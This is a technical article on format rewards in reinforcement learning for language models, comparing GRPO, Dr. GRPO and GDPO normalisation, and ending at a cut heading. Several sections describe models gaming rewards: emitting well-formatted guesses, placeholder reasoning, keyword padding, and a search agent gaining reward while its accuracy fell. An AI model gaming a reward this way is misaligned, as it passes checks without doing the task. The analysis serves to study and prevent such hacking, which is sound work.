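Dropping the division by the group's standard deviation never changes the sign of an advantage, so under the equal-weight sum the four readable wrong answers still get a positive advantage, +0.25. It does change the size of all advantages, so the learning rate may need adjusting. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the reduction at nearly threefold for a group of eight with one correct answer.

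### Filtering by correctness or by total reward

A programmer who adds dynamic sampling to a tiered reward might test the total reward instead of counting correct answers.

```python
keep_by_total = max(total) > min(total)
keep_by_correctness = 0 < sum(correct) < len(correct)
```

When the reward is only 1 or 0, filtering groups on total reward and filtering them on correctness give the same result. With a 0.1 tier for readable wrong answers, an all-wrong group with both readable and unreadable answers passes the total-reward filter but fails the correctness filter. At a 5% success rate, with half of the wrong answers readable, the total-reward filter keeps nearly every group, but about two thirds of those groups contain a signal about format alone. The correctness filter keeps about a third of the groups, so training has to sample roughly three prompts for every one it uses. *DAPO* filters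 on correctness alone, although its total reward also included a length penalty that could differ between wrong answers.

Filtering by correctness also removes the format signal that a base model may need at the start. If the model rarely produces a readable answer, almost no group contains a correct one, and sampling continues without filling the batch. The filter is better suited to later training, when most outputs are readable. It also leaves groups with both correct and incorrect answers unchanged, so it can't fix a reward that gives format and correctness equal weight.

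### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO stands for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization and comes from NVIDIA. For a correctness reward c and a format reward f, it first computes

$$A_i = w_c\,\frac{c_i - \text{mean}(c)}{\text{std}(c)} + w_f\,\frac{f_i - \text{mean}(f)}{\text{std}(f)}$$

It then subtracts the mean of these values over the whole batch and divides by their standard deviation over the batch.

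The weights multiply rewards that are already normalised, so they keep their effect in a group where every answer is wrong. With w_c at 1 and w_f at 0.1, the correctness term in that group is 0 and the format term is ±0.1. In the other group, the correct rollout gets 2.65 for correctness and 0.077 for format. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation, 0.73, gives the values in the table. The 0.1 has to be a weight in this formula, because if the format function returns 0.1 instead of 1 and the weight is 1, the normalisation cancels the 0.1 as before.

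There are two limits to this protection. If no group in the batch contains a correct answer, the batch consists only of format differences, and dividing by the batch's standard deviation brings them back to full size. A large batch makes this unlikely unless the model solves almost nothing. The other limit is the weight itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a configuration for TRL, Hugging Face's training library, condensed here:

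```python
config = GRPOConfig(
    multi_objective_aggregation="normalize_then_sum",
    reward_weights=[1.0, 0.5],  # correctness, format
    num_generations=8,
)
```

With a format weight of 0.5, the readable wrong answers in the group with one correct rollout get an advantage of about +0.01 before the batch step. Any higher weight reinforces them more, and equal weights raise their advantage to +0.40.

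Separate normalisation doesn't resolve every tie either. Liu, Dong and colleagues describe a group of three in which two rollouts earn only one reward and the last earns only the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives each rollout an advantage of 0. They say GDPO would not, but with equal weights the two normalised terms are exact opposites and cancel, so the advantages are still 0. In the group of four worked out earlier, the tie in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward between a correct answer without tags and a wrong answer with them also remains, though unequal weights break both ties.

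A format reward that nearly every rollout earns can still have a large effect under GDPO. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) notes that a reward with little variance still produces large normalised advantages, and treats this as useful for rare safety violations. With a format reward, whenever one rollout in a group of eight is unreadable, it gets an advantage of −2.65 times the format weight, even when most of the group is correct.

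### Reducing the format reward over time

The format-only run in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* suggests that a format reward is most useful early in training. The reward could therefore start at 0.1 and be lowered gradually to 0.

Under GRPO this produces a fairly abrupt change on hard problems, where most groups are all wrong. At 0.01 the gap between readable and unreadable wrong answers has shrunk from 0.32 to 0.03 in the group with one correct answer, but the advantages in the all-wrong group are still +1 and −1. They stay there until the tier is small enough for the floor to matter, and then they collapse.

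Lowering the tier does have a gradual effect under Dr. GRPO, where the advantages in the all-wrong group shrink from ±0.05 to ±0.005. Under GDPO, the schedule should lower the weight w_f. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) also changes a reward over time with GDPO, but it phases in a length penalty during a warm-up rather than phasing a reward out. With plain GRPO, a team could apply the 0.1 tier to a shrinking share of prompts, or switch it off once the parse rate is high. These suggestions follow from the formulas and still need testing in a training run.

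### GDPO on tool calling, mathematics and code

In GDPO's most relevant experiment, Liu, Dong and colleagues trained models to call software tools, using 4,000 examples for 100 steps with four rollouts per question. The format reward is 1 if the output has all the required fields in order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward runs from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names and parameters match the reference. The table gives averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool use.

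| Model and training method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO was better on both measures for both models, though its lead in format on the larger model is only 0.6 points.

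Removing the division, as Dr. GRPO does, risks leaving the model unable to learn the format. Without the division, the correctness reward rose about as far as with GDPO, but format compliance fell from 4.7% to 0%. The correctness reward spans six points and the format reward only one, so without rescaling, a difference in format has little effect on training. That would explain slow learning, but not the fall. The model may have found outputs that scored well on correctness while leaving out part of the required structure.

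The mathematics experiments replace the format reward with a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens. Like many format rules, this limit is much easier to meet than the problems are to solve. After training with GDPO, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.4% on AIME, with 6.5% of its answers overlong. With GRPO, it scored 23.1%, with 10.8% overlong. Before training, it scored 29.8%, with 91.5% overlong, so GDPO shortened the answers with almost no loss of accuracy. GRPO was slightly ahead in some other comparisons, such as Qwen3-4B on the AMC, another mathematics competition (85.2% against 84.3%).

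Under either method, lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Liu, Dong and colleagues conclude that weights alone are unreliable when one reward is much easier to earn than another. They had more success when they gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, that model's AIME accuracy then rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The same condition on a format reward would give every wrong answer 0, so a group with no correct answers would again have no signal, and a base model would get no early help with the format.

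On programming problems, a third reward went to code that ran without errors, which is closer to a format check. GDPO reduced the share of faulty programs on all four test sets. On CodeContests, for example, the share fell from 3.9% to 2.5%, while both methods passed 65.6% of test cases.

*Two is better than one* (2026) provides a separate comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using two reward channels. One channel combined a format reward with a score based on grouping the model's answers, and the other measured the model's own certainty. Accuracy held its peak through training when the channels were normalised separately, but peaked early and drifted down when they were added before normalisation. The result supports separate normalisation but provides little evidence about format in particular, because the format reward shared a channel with another score.

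### A contrary result with a search agent

Verma also tried normalising each reward separately, on a model that answers questions by searching over several turns, and none of four versions beat the existing method. He developed his own method, Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, and warns readers not to confuse it with NVIDIA's, which is also abbreviated GDPO. His experiment therefore tests the same idea but does not replicate NVIDIA's results.

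| | NVIDIA's tool-calling experiment | Verma's search agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | correctness and format | answer overlap (F1), grounding in sources, cost, redundancy, action penalty |
| Compared with | GRPO on the plain sum | a sum in which credit for behaviour depends on correctness, plus a change to clipping |
| Runs | five per method | four successive versions |
| Result | higher accuracy and better format | no version beat the baseline |

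Verma argues that the method needs rewards that vary independently, while his moved together. A rollout that searches well tends to be better grounded and cost more, so he argues that the separate advantages conflict and partly cancel. This fits the cost term, which penalises the searches that help the answer. It fits F1 and grounding less well, because rewards that rise together produce advantages of the same sign, which add up. His other explanation, that the extra channels diluted the F1 signal, is more convincing, because with five equally weighted channels, correctness would be only one of five terms of similar size.

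The runs are also hard to interpret. One crashed or became unstable, another ran out of memory at about step 213, and Verma gives no accuracy figures for any of the four. The later versions changed the rewards as well as the normalisation, so they show that separate normalisation didn't fix this project, but not whether it caused the failure.

A reward made of correctness and format resembles NVIDIA's tool-calling task more closely. Its two terms usually agree, because a rollout has to be readable before the verifier can mark it correct. They conflict when the format rule requires more than the extractor needs, as when a correct boxed answer lacks think tags. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a correction for correlated rewards, but when added to GDPO's batch step, it multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same factor, so the reward weights still determine whether a correct answer without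 tags ranks above a wrong one with them.

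## Models that earn the format reward without solving the task

A format reward can make a quick guess earn more reward on average than an attempt to solve the problem. A guess is short, and its answer can almost always be extracted, while a long solution may hit the token limit before it reaches an answer. If the model rarely solves the problem either way, the guess's more reliable format reward can outweigh its lower accuracy.

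### When guessing beats reasoning

Let w be the reward for a readable wrong answer when a correct one earns 1 and an unreadable one earns 0. A correct answer must be readable before the verifier can accept it, so the expected reward is

$$E = w\,P(\text{readable}) + (1-w)\,P(\text{correct})$$

Suppose a model can respond to a hard puzzle with an immediate guess or with long reasoning. Its guesses are always readable and 2% of them are correct. Its long attempts are correct 5% of the time, but only 60% of them are readable because the rest run out of tokens.

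| Format credit w | Quick guess | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| 0.05 | 0.069 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.118 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 (equal-weight sum) | 0.510 | 0.325 |

With the common value of 0.1, the guess has the higher expected reward even though it is correct less than half as often. If reasoning is more accurate by Δc and guessing is more readable by Δr, the two are equal at

$$w^* = \frac{\Delta c}{\Delta c + \Delta r} = \frac{0.03}{0.03 + 0.40} \approx 0.07$$

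The figures are invented, but a success rate near 2% is realistic for an untrained model. In *Offline Learning and Forgetting for Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 2.2% of 1,000 Countdown puzzles before fine-tuning, although it wrote out its reasoning instead of guessing.

Under GRPO, setting w below 0.07 isn't enough to stop training from favoring guesses, because GRPO rescales rewards even in groups where every answer is wrong. In a group with four guesses and four long attempts, this happens about 75% of the time. When w is small, the guesses get an advantage about 0.66 higher than the long attempts, averaged over all groups with this mix. Without any format reward, the long attempts get an advantage about 0.09 higher than the guesses.

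Raising the token limit helps more. If 95% of long attempts could finish, and were right as often as those that finished before, reasoning would be correct 7.9% of the time and the break-even value of w would rise to 0.54. Reasoning would also come out slightly ahead under GRPO. The assumed accuracy is probably optimistic, because the attempts that need the most tokens may also be the least likely to succeed.

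### Format near 1 and accuracy near 0

Verma describes the extreme case, in which the format reward climbs to 1 while accuracy stays at 0. He says this is the most common failure in the community threads he surveyed, but he doesn't name a model or show a training log. He attributes the failure to the model learning whichever part of the reward it can already earn.

A run can get stuck earning only the format reward. Once every rollout has the required format, the model can learn only from groups that contain a correct answer. If 2% of guesses are right, about 15% of groups of eight rollouts contain a correct answer, but if 0.1% are right, fewer than 1% do. Even at 2%, the correct rollouts are mostly lucky guesses, so training on them reinforces guessing.

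A high format reward early in training does not by itself mean that training is failing. In *Format Reward Function in GRPO Training Doesn't Stabilise*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user describes training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with four rollouts per prompt. The format reward quickly rose to nearly 1, and then the accuracy reward began to improve.

Very small models may be less likely to get past the first stage. The TinyZero team warns that the base version of Qwen2.5-0.5B fails to learn reasoning on Countdown. The team doesn't say what the model learned instead, so the warning is only weak evidence that format credit was the cause.

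### Seven shortcuts in Logic-RL

*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed list of shortcuts. Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model had to work out who was who, putting its reasoning in think tags and its conclusion in answer tags. The table below lists the shortcuts they saw under their early, looser rules, with a check that could catch each one in the right-hand column.

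| What the model did | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Answered without a think section | require both pairs of tags |
| Put its reasoning inside the answer tags | accept only a list of names and roles there |
| Guessed repeatedly without reasoning | allow one answer section, which still permits a single guess |
| Added irrelevant nonsense to the answer | reject text outside the tags |
| Gave a correct answer in a form the extractor couldn't read | fix the extractor or state the form in the prompt |
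| Went back to thinking after answering | require the tags in a fixed order |
| Repeated the question, or wrote "thinking process here", instead of reasoning | no reliable structural check |

The correct answer that the extractor couldn't read is an extraction failure, since the model gains nothing from it. The placeholder text may come from the prompt, which shows the words "reasoning process here" between think tags.

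Xie and colleagues tightened the rules to require that each tag appear exactly once and in order, and that the response contain genuine reasoning and a readable conclusion. They call the result "nearly unhackable", but they don't test the rules one at a time or explain how a program recognises genuine reasoning. A regular expression can check that the think section contains text or meets a minimum length, but a model can pass either check by copying the question.

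Their final reward still gives a lot of credit for format. It adds a format score of 1 (correct) or −1 (incorrect) to an answer score of 2 for a correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for a missing or unreadable one. In the correct format, a correct answer totals 3 and a wrong one −0.5. An output that fails the format check totals −3 if it also gets −2 for its answer. If the totals are rescaled so that −3 becomes 0 and 3 becomes 1, the well-formatted wrong answer gets 0.42. Rescaling the answer scores alone, which are the same as *MiniOpt*'s, would give it only 0.125.

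The 7-billion-parameter model nevertheless learned to solve the puzzles, and its average accuracy rose from 19% to 89%. The break-even formula suggests why. On puzzles of the sizes used in training, the model initially got about 17% right, compared with about 5% for random guessing. With w at 0.42, that lead means reasoning earns at least as much reward as guessing if its outputs are readable no more than 17 percentage points less often. The model's outputs initially averaged 500 tokens, with a limit of 4,096, so truncation was probably rare.

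A much smaller instruct model, with 0.5 billion parameters, did worse with the original Logic-RL rules. In besthub.dev's *Experiments with Reinforcement Learning Fine‑Tuning of a 0.5B Qwen Model*, it earned reward just for formatting its output, after which its reasoning shrank to a few dozen tokens. The experimenter then changed the reward so that an output scored highly only if both its format and its answer were correct. This is one informal account, but the result is what the formula predicts for a model that gains little accuracy from reasoning.

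### Endless text after the answer

A loose format rule can also fail to teach the model to stop. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero RL to models with up to a trillion parameters. Because computing resources were limited, they used their smaller model, with 104 billion parameters, to compare two format rules. The reward was the sum of a correctness term and a format term, each 0 or 1.

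| | Looser rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Required structure | a think section, then the rest of the response | a think section, then an answer section with both tags |
| Required ending | none | an end-of-sequence token after the last closing tag |
| Output length | rose rapidly | no runaway growth |
| What happened | reward stayed flat, with endless garbled text after the answer | outputs stopped properly |

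The training algorithm's handling of length may have made this worse. In the first stage, Tang and colleagues summed the update over all tokens without dividing by response length, to encourage longer reasoning. If a rollout contains 1,000 tokens of correct solution followed by 9,000 tokens of garbled text, and the verifier accepts the answer, every token gets the same positive advantage, so 90% of the reinforced tokens are garbled.

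The experiment doesn't show which part of the stricter rule mattered, because it added the answer tags and the end-of-sequence requirement together. Tang and colleagues say that only properly terminated rollouts received any credit, but their formula would give a reward of 1 to a correct answer in the wrong format. If the stricter rule also withheld the correctness reward, the improvement may not be due to the format term alone.

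A structural check that covers both the Logic-RL tag order and the Ring-Zero ending is short:

```python
def well_formed(output, stopped):
    tags = [think_open, think_close, answer_open, answer_close]
    if any(output.count(tag) != 1 for tag in tags):
        return False
    places = [output.index(tag) for tag in tags]
    ends_with_answer = output.rstrip().endswith(answer_close)
    return places == sorted(places) and ends_with_answer and stopped
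```

The four names stand for the tag strings, and `stopped` is true if the model emitted an end-of-sequence token before reaching the limit. If the prompt already ends with the opening think tag, as Xie and colleagues recommend, the code must add that tag back to the output before the check. It must also remove any end-of-sequence marker left in the decoded text. Missing either step could make the function reject every rollout.

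### Rewards for words such as "Step" and "Therefore"

Some reward functions give credit for words that often appear in careful reasoning. One scheme in Pradipta's thesis, for example, rewarded phrases such as "Step 1". A program can detect these words easily, but a model can write them without doing the reasoning. If "Step" and "Therefore" each earn 0.1, the output "Step 1: guess. Therefore, 12." earns 0.2 whether or not 12 is correct. Rewarding every occurrence is worse, because at 0.05 each, 21 repetitions of "Step" earn more than a correct answer worth 1.

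Xie and colleagues compared the answer scores of responses that contained particular words with those of responses that did not. They did not reward the words themselves. Responses with "verify" or "re-evaluate" scored higher, while those with "recheck" or the unhyphenated "reevaluate" scored lower, although the model almost never wrote "reevaluate". These words mean nearly the same thing, so the differences probably reflect the kinds of response in which they appeared. Rewarding "verify" would make the word more common, but it could then stop predicting good answers. As with the trigger words planted in the decimal task, the effect of a word depends on what else the model writes alongside it.

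Keyword rewards may also be unnecessary for larger models. Tang and colleagues found that their trillion-parameter model wrote headings such as "Step 1" without any reward for them, while their 104-billion-parameter model needed a hand-designed reward to produce structured formatting and self-verification. They do not say whether that reward counted words or how it affected accuracy, so the comparison does not show that keyword rewards improve smaller models.

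### The search agent whose accuracy fell

Verma describes in more detail a model that gained reward while getting worse at its task. His 4-billion-parameter search agent at first earned reward for answer overlap (F1) and grounding, and lost it for excess searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. The reward was the sum of these five terms, so the agent could gain from well-grounded text and few searches even when its answer was wrong.

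| Training step | Training score | Exact-match accuracy on held-out questions | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | rising | about 26.8% | grounding improving |
| 1,000 | about 0.50 | about 19.9% | grounding about 88%, about one search per question |
| 1,302 | collapsed | poor | outputs too long and truncated |
| 1,416 | collapsed again | poor | maximum length already doubled |

Doubling the length limit did not prevent the second collapse, so Verma blamed the structure of the reward. Part of his explanation is that the agent learned to "search a lot", but the recorded average of about one search per question suggests the opposite. The agent may have learned to give up too early, because searching only once avoids most of the penalties on searches and repeated queries.

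His solution was to make the other terms depend on correctness. If B is the grounding reward minus the three penalties and σ is the logistic function, the new reward is

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,B$$

The multiplier on B is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1, so a completely wrong answer earns nothing for grounding. A smooth multiplier is useful because it still gives partly correct answers some credit for good behaviour. This is a better reason for it than Verma's, which is that it keeps the reward differentiable, because GRPO doesn't differentiate the reward function and uses only the reward's value for each rollout. The multiplier also removes the penalties from completely wrong answers, so they score the same whether their tool calls are malformed or valid.

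Verma reports that the conditional reward stopped the reward hacking. However, in his later comparison, a run with the plain sum did not collapse, although its results were worse and declined. The conditional reward therefore improved the agent, but the original collapse may also have depended on other training settings. Verma also tried removing all the extra terms, but the run on F1 alone collapsed into excessive searching, and he stopped it at about step 600.

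### Giving format credit only to correct answers

When a reward combines correctness and format, this fix has two versions. One gives a format bonus only to correct answers, and the other requires both correctness and format for any reward. They compare with the usual sum as follows, where c and f are again 1 or 0.

| Output | Sum: 0.9c + 0.1f | Bonus for correct answers: c(0.9 + 0.1f) | Both required: c × f |
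|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, good format | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, bad format | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wrong, good format | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, bad format | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions give every wrong answer a reward of 0, which removes the incentive to make readable guesses. If the format rule requires only a readable answer, both versions are the same as dropping the format reward. In the earlier example, the expected reward is then 0.05 for reasoning and 0.02 for guessing.

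Making only part of the reward conditional can leave format credit available to wrong answers. *SAIL-RL* (2025), which trains models that process images and text, uses

$$R = \alpha\,(R_{\text{judge}} \cdot R_{\text{think}} \cdot R_{\text{answer}}) + (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{format}}$$

The judge term scores the model's decision about whether a question needs reasoning, and the think term scores the reasoning itself. If a model skips the reasoning on a hard question and guesses correctly, the judge term is 0, so the answer earns nothing, but the model still earns the format reward. With α at 0.9 and the figures from the earlier example, guessing earns 0.1 and reasoning earns at most 0.105, so the product reverses the preference for guessing by at most 0.005.

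Some informal evidence supports removing credit from wrong answers. The blog post *Binary Beats Tiered* compares a right-or-wrong reward with a tiered one on GSM8K and favours the right-or-wrong reward. The tiered reward gave 8 for a correct answer in the right format and at least 1.6 for a wrong one, with up to 1.2 more for being close, so a wrong answer could earn 20% to 35% of the full reward. Because the scheme also rewarded closeness, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format credit.

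The drawback of conditional format credit is that a group without a correct answer provides no training signal. At Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's 2.2% success rate on Countdown, about 84% of groups of 8 and 70% of groups of 16 would contain no correct answer. These shares would be higher if some puzzles were much harder than others, because the successes would be concentrated in fewer groups. Verma acknowledges this limit. His conditional reward worked because F1 gives credit to partly correct answers, so many rollouts scored above zero.

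Giving the format reward only when the answer is correct loses little if most groups of sampled responses contain a correct answer. If nearly all groups are entirely wrong, the model gets almost no early help with the format. Sampling one group per prompt from the starting model shows how common such groups are. An unconditional format reward would help the model learn the format but may also teach it to guess, so it is better to raise the success rate first.

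### Starting with easier problems or examples

On easier problems, a model can produce correct answers without any format credit. In Countdown, two different numbers can form only six basic expressions: one sum, two differences, one product and two quotients. If one of them equals the target, a random choice is right about 17% of the time, and about 77% of groups of eight random choices contain a correct answer. Guessing also earns more on these puzzles than on harder ones, but a model that checks all six expressions can be right nearly every time, so reasoning has a clear advantage. Training can then move on to puzzles with three or four numbers.

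In *Multi-Stage Curriculum GRPO for Countdown*, Yu and Ranjith identify groups without any reward as the main obstacle on this task and train in stages to overcome it. Tang and colleagues also started with easier problems, switched to harder ones after 2,800 steps and gradually raised the token limit from about 4,000 to 64,000. Their training was stable, but they did not compare it with a run that started on hard problems. Xie and colleagues say a well-designed order always beat random shuffling, but their main run mixed puzzles with three to seven characters from the start. Their model could already solve some of the smaller puzzles, so it did not need a gradual introduction.

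Brief supervised fine-tuning can teach the format directly. The examples should be complete solutions that fit well within the token limit, because examples with only a formatted answer would teach the model to skip the reasoning. Verma's search agent needed this fine-tuning before it could produce tool calls worth grading. The user in the forum thread found that reinforcement learning left the format reward at about 0.96, while fine-tuning on examples brought it to almost 1.

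Learning the format from examples does not guarantee good outputs. In *Binary Beats Tiered*, the fine-tuned model had learned the format and the reasoning but still produced repetition loops and garbage after its answers. Fine-tuning on examples first also gives up zero RL and the freer exploration DeepSeek hoped it would allow. It may make little difference for models that already follow the format well. Xie and colleagues found nearly identical training curves for the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B, with slightly higher test accuracy for the instruct version.

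## Strict format rules that reject correct answers

When a model solves a problem but leaves out the required box or tags, a strict format rule gives the solution the same reward as a wrong answer, or a lower one. Training then makes the correct reasoning less likely.

Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, four are correct but only one of those boxes its answer, and two of the four wrong rollouts box theirs. The table gives the GRPO advantages under four rewards. The lenient extractor finds answers with or without a box, while the strict one finds only boxed answers.

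| Reward | Correct, boxed (1 rollout) | Correct, no box (3) | Wrong, boxed (2) | Wrong, no box (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient extractor, 1 or 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Strict extractor, 1 or 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 1 or 0, but −1 for a missing box | +2.12 | −0.71 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| Lenient extractor, 0.9 for correctness plus 0.1 for the box | +1.16 | +0.94 | −0.88 | −1.11 |

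The strict extractor treats the three correct but unboxed solutions as wrong. The −1 penalty is worse because it gives those solutions a negative advantage and the two wrong boxed answers a positive one. The weighted sum also favors boxed answers, but it still reinforces all four correct solutions.

### A penalty of −1 for a missing box

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested such a penalty in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. They applied zero RL to ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. Their usual reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They also trained two of the models with a reward of −1 for any response that broke the format rule, such as one without a boxed answer. The accuracy figures below are averages over six mathematics tests.

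| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| After training on correctness alone | 22.0% | 55.2% |
| Accuracy with the penalty | no improvement, then collapse | fell later in training |
| Response length with the penalty | rose rapidly early on | fell sharply later in training |

Zeng and colleagues plot the penalized runs without stating final scores, so the size of the drop is hard to compare with other results. They explain that many base models can't follow the format at first, so the penalty falls on many correct attempts and discourages exploration. In their account, training pushed Llama toward matching the format, and it never learned to answer correctly.

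This explanation fits Llama better than Qwen, which followed the format from the start. The reward levels suggest another reason for Qwen's shorter responses. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the levels 1, 0 and −1 become 1, 0.5 and 0, the same proportions as the equal-weight sum. By the break-even formula, longer reasoning then lowers the expected reward unless it raises accuracy by at least as many percentage points as it lowers the chance of finishing with a boxed answer. However, most models in the study reached the length limit in fewer than 5% of responses under the usual reward, so this pressure toward shorter responses may have been weak outside the all-wrong groups, where GRPO amplifies it.

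Llama's prompt may also have contributed to its collapse. In the main experiments, the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step" and didn't mention a box. If the penalized run used the same prompt, the model could learn the rule only by producing a box by chance. Zeng and colleagues chose the simple prompt because more complex ones made weak models produce irrelevant text early in training.

The experiment is good evidence against a large penalty on a base model that rarely uses the format. It doesn't test a small bonus such as 0.1, or a strict extractor that gives 0 to an unboxed answer.

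### How a correctness reward teaches format

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* used the milder version of a strict rule, giving a correct answer outside the answer tags a reward of 0. Its models learned the format without a format reward.

If the extractor can read a share p of rollouts and a share a of those are correct, the expected reward is p × a. Making a rollout readable raises its average reward from 0 to a, so the incentive to use the format equals the model's accuracy. That incentive is 0.4 for a model that is right 40% of the time, which is more than a typical format reward offers, and zero for a model that is never right.

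The model must first produce some rollouts that are both correct and readable. The table assumes that 40% of readable answers are correct and that all problems are equally hard.

| Initial parse rate | Correct and readable | Groups of 8 with at least one such rollout | Groups of 64 with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 3% | 23% |
| 5% | 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 20% | 8% | 49% | over 99% |
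| 50% | 20% | 83% | over 99% |
| 90% | 36% | 97% | over 99% |

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* trained under favorable conditions. It started from Qwen2.5 base models and sampled 64 rollouts per prompt. Its prompt asked for the answer tags twice, showed an example and ended with an opening think tag. The team had also removed problems that a language model never solved. Training used PPO, whose value model can provide a signal even when every rollout fails, but PPO still can't reinforce a readable correct answer that never appears. These results don't establish the project's broader claim that a simple correctness rule is "not only sufficient but optimal", since a base model that writes the tags in 1% of its outputs would find it much harder to start learning.

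The planted errors in the decimal arithmetic task support the same conclusion, since models that could already write an accepted form soon stopped using the one the verifier rejected.

### What a mismatched template takes away

The initial parse rate and accuracy depend on the prompt template. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five mathematics tests with different prompts. The table gives average accuracy before any training.

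| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen's template, which asks for a box | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek's template, with think and answer tags | 7.9% | 0.0% |

Changing the text around the question dropped the 7-billion-parameter model from the best score in the table to zero. These scores don't separate wrong answers from answers the grader couldn't parse, so the zero may reflect both.

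Liu and colleagues then trained the smaller model with Dr. GRPO. With a suitable set of questions, it reached about 40% accuracy with each of the three templates they tried (DeepSeek's, Qwen's and the question alone). Accuracy rose by about 32 points with DeepSeek's template but only about 7 with the question alone, so most of the larger gain came from recovering ability that the template had suppressed. Recovering it also required more varied data. With DeepSeek's template, accuracy levelled off lower when the model trained on a narrow set of questions, while with Qwen's template the best result came from training on GSM8K's simple word problems.

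No template is best for every model, since the one that did so much harm here helped the Llama and DeepSeek base models.

Even the first two tokens of the response can matter. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the opening of each response and let the model continue. Starting Olmo-3-7B with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay" raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement learning. The fixed opening had the same effect as about 100 training steps in their own GRPO runs on Olmo, and about 50 on Qwen3-14B. Training alone also made the same openings more common, raising their share of Olmo's responses from 14% to 65%.

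The search for an opening needs no reference answers. It samples 16 continuations of each of 20 likely openings on 30 problems and drops any opening that raises the share of missing answers by more than 10 percentage points. It then picks the remaining opening whose final answers agree most often. The best opening differed between models and prompts, so a team would have to repeat the search for its own setup.

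### The accuracy cost of structured output

A format rule may also lower accuracy by changing how the model reasons, even if the extractor reads every answer. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. They made 144 comparisons across six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic questions. The structured formats significantly lowered accuracy in 72 comparisons and raised it in 4.

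Lee and colleagues' XML format is the closest to DeepSeek's tags, with one section for reasoning and one for the answer. Asking for it in the prompt lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 4 to 14 points, depending on the model. Extraction errors are unlikely to explain much of this drop, because they used a language model to grade the answers. They did so after finding that rule-based extraction kept missing correct answers inside the markup, which made the drop look larger than it was.

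Constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format, raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Free-form answers reached 61.5% accuracy. Structured responses were shorter than free-form ones in 71% of pairs, and answers changed from right to wrong most often where the length changed most. When the model first answered freely and then reformatted its answer, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in 2.

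Three of the four commercial models in the study, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing when prompted for structure. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found a very different result for Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 of the hardest MATH problems.

| Model | Brief step-by-step prompt | Detailed prompt, answer in prose | Detailed prompt, answer in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
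| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The JSON prompt was 1,774 characters long and required separate fields for the known values, the approach and a check of each step. Much of Haiku's loss came from responses that ran out of tokens, but GPT-4o-mini's loss remained even with four times the token limit and no truncation. Lee and colleagues used simpler structures and a wider range of problems, which could explain the disagreement.

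Fan attributes the losses to a lack of spare capacity, arguing that a model near its limit can't reason while maintaining the structure. But Haiku and Sonnet were almost equally accurate with the brief prompt, so using that accuracy to measure capacity wouldn't have predicted which model would lose accuracy. Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues (2026) that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, so the losses are far from universal.

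In Fan's experiment too, reasoning freely before writing the JSON recovered most of the loss, raising Haiku's score from 54.3% to 82.0%. A rule that requires only a boxed answer after free reasoning follows a similar order, so it should cause a smaller loss than a rule that structures every step. Both studies used models that had already learned to follow instructions, without training them further on the required format. They therefore measure the loss at the start of training, and reinforcement learning may reduce it.

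### When strict rules work

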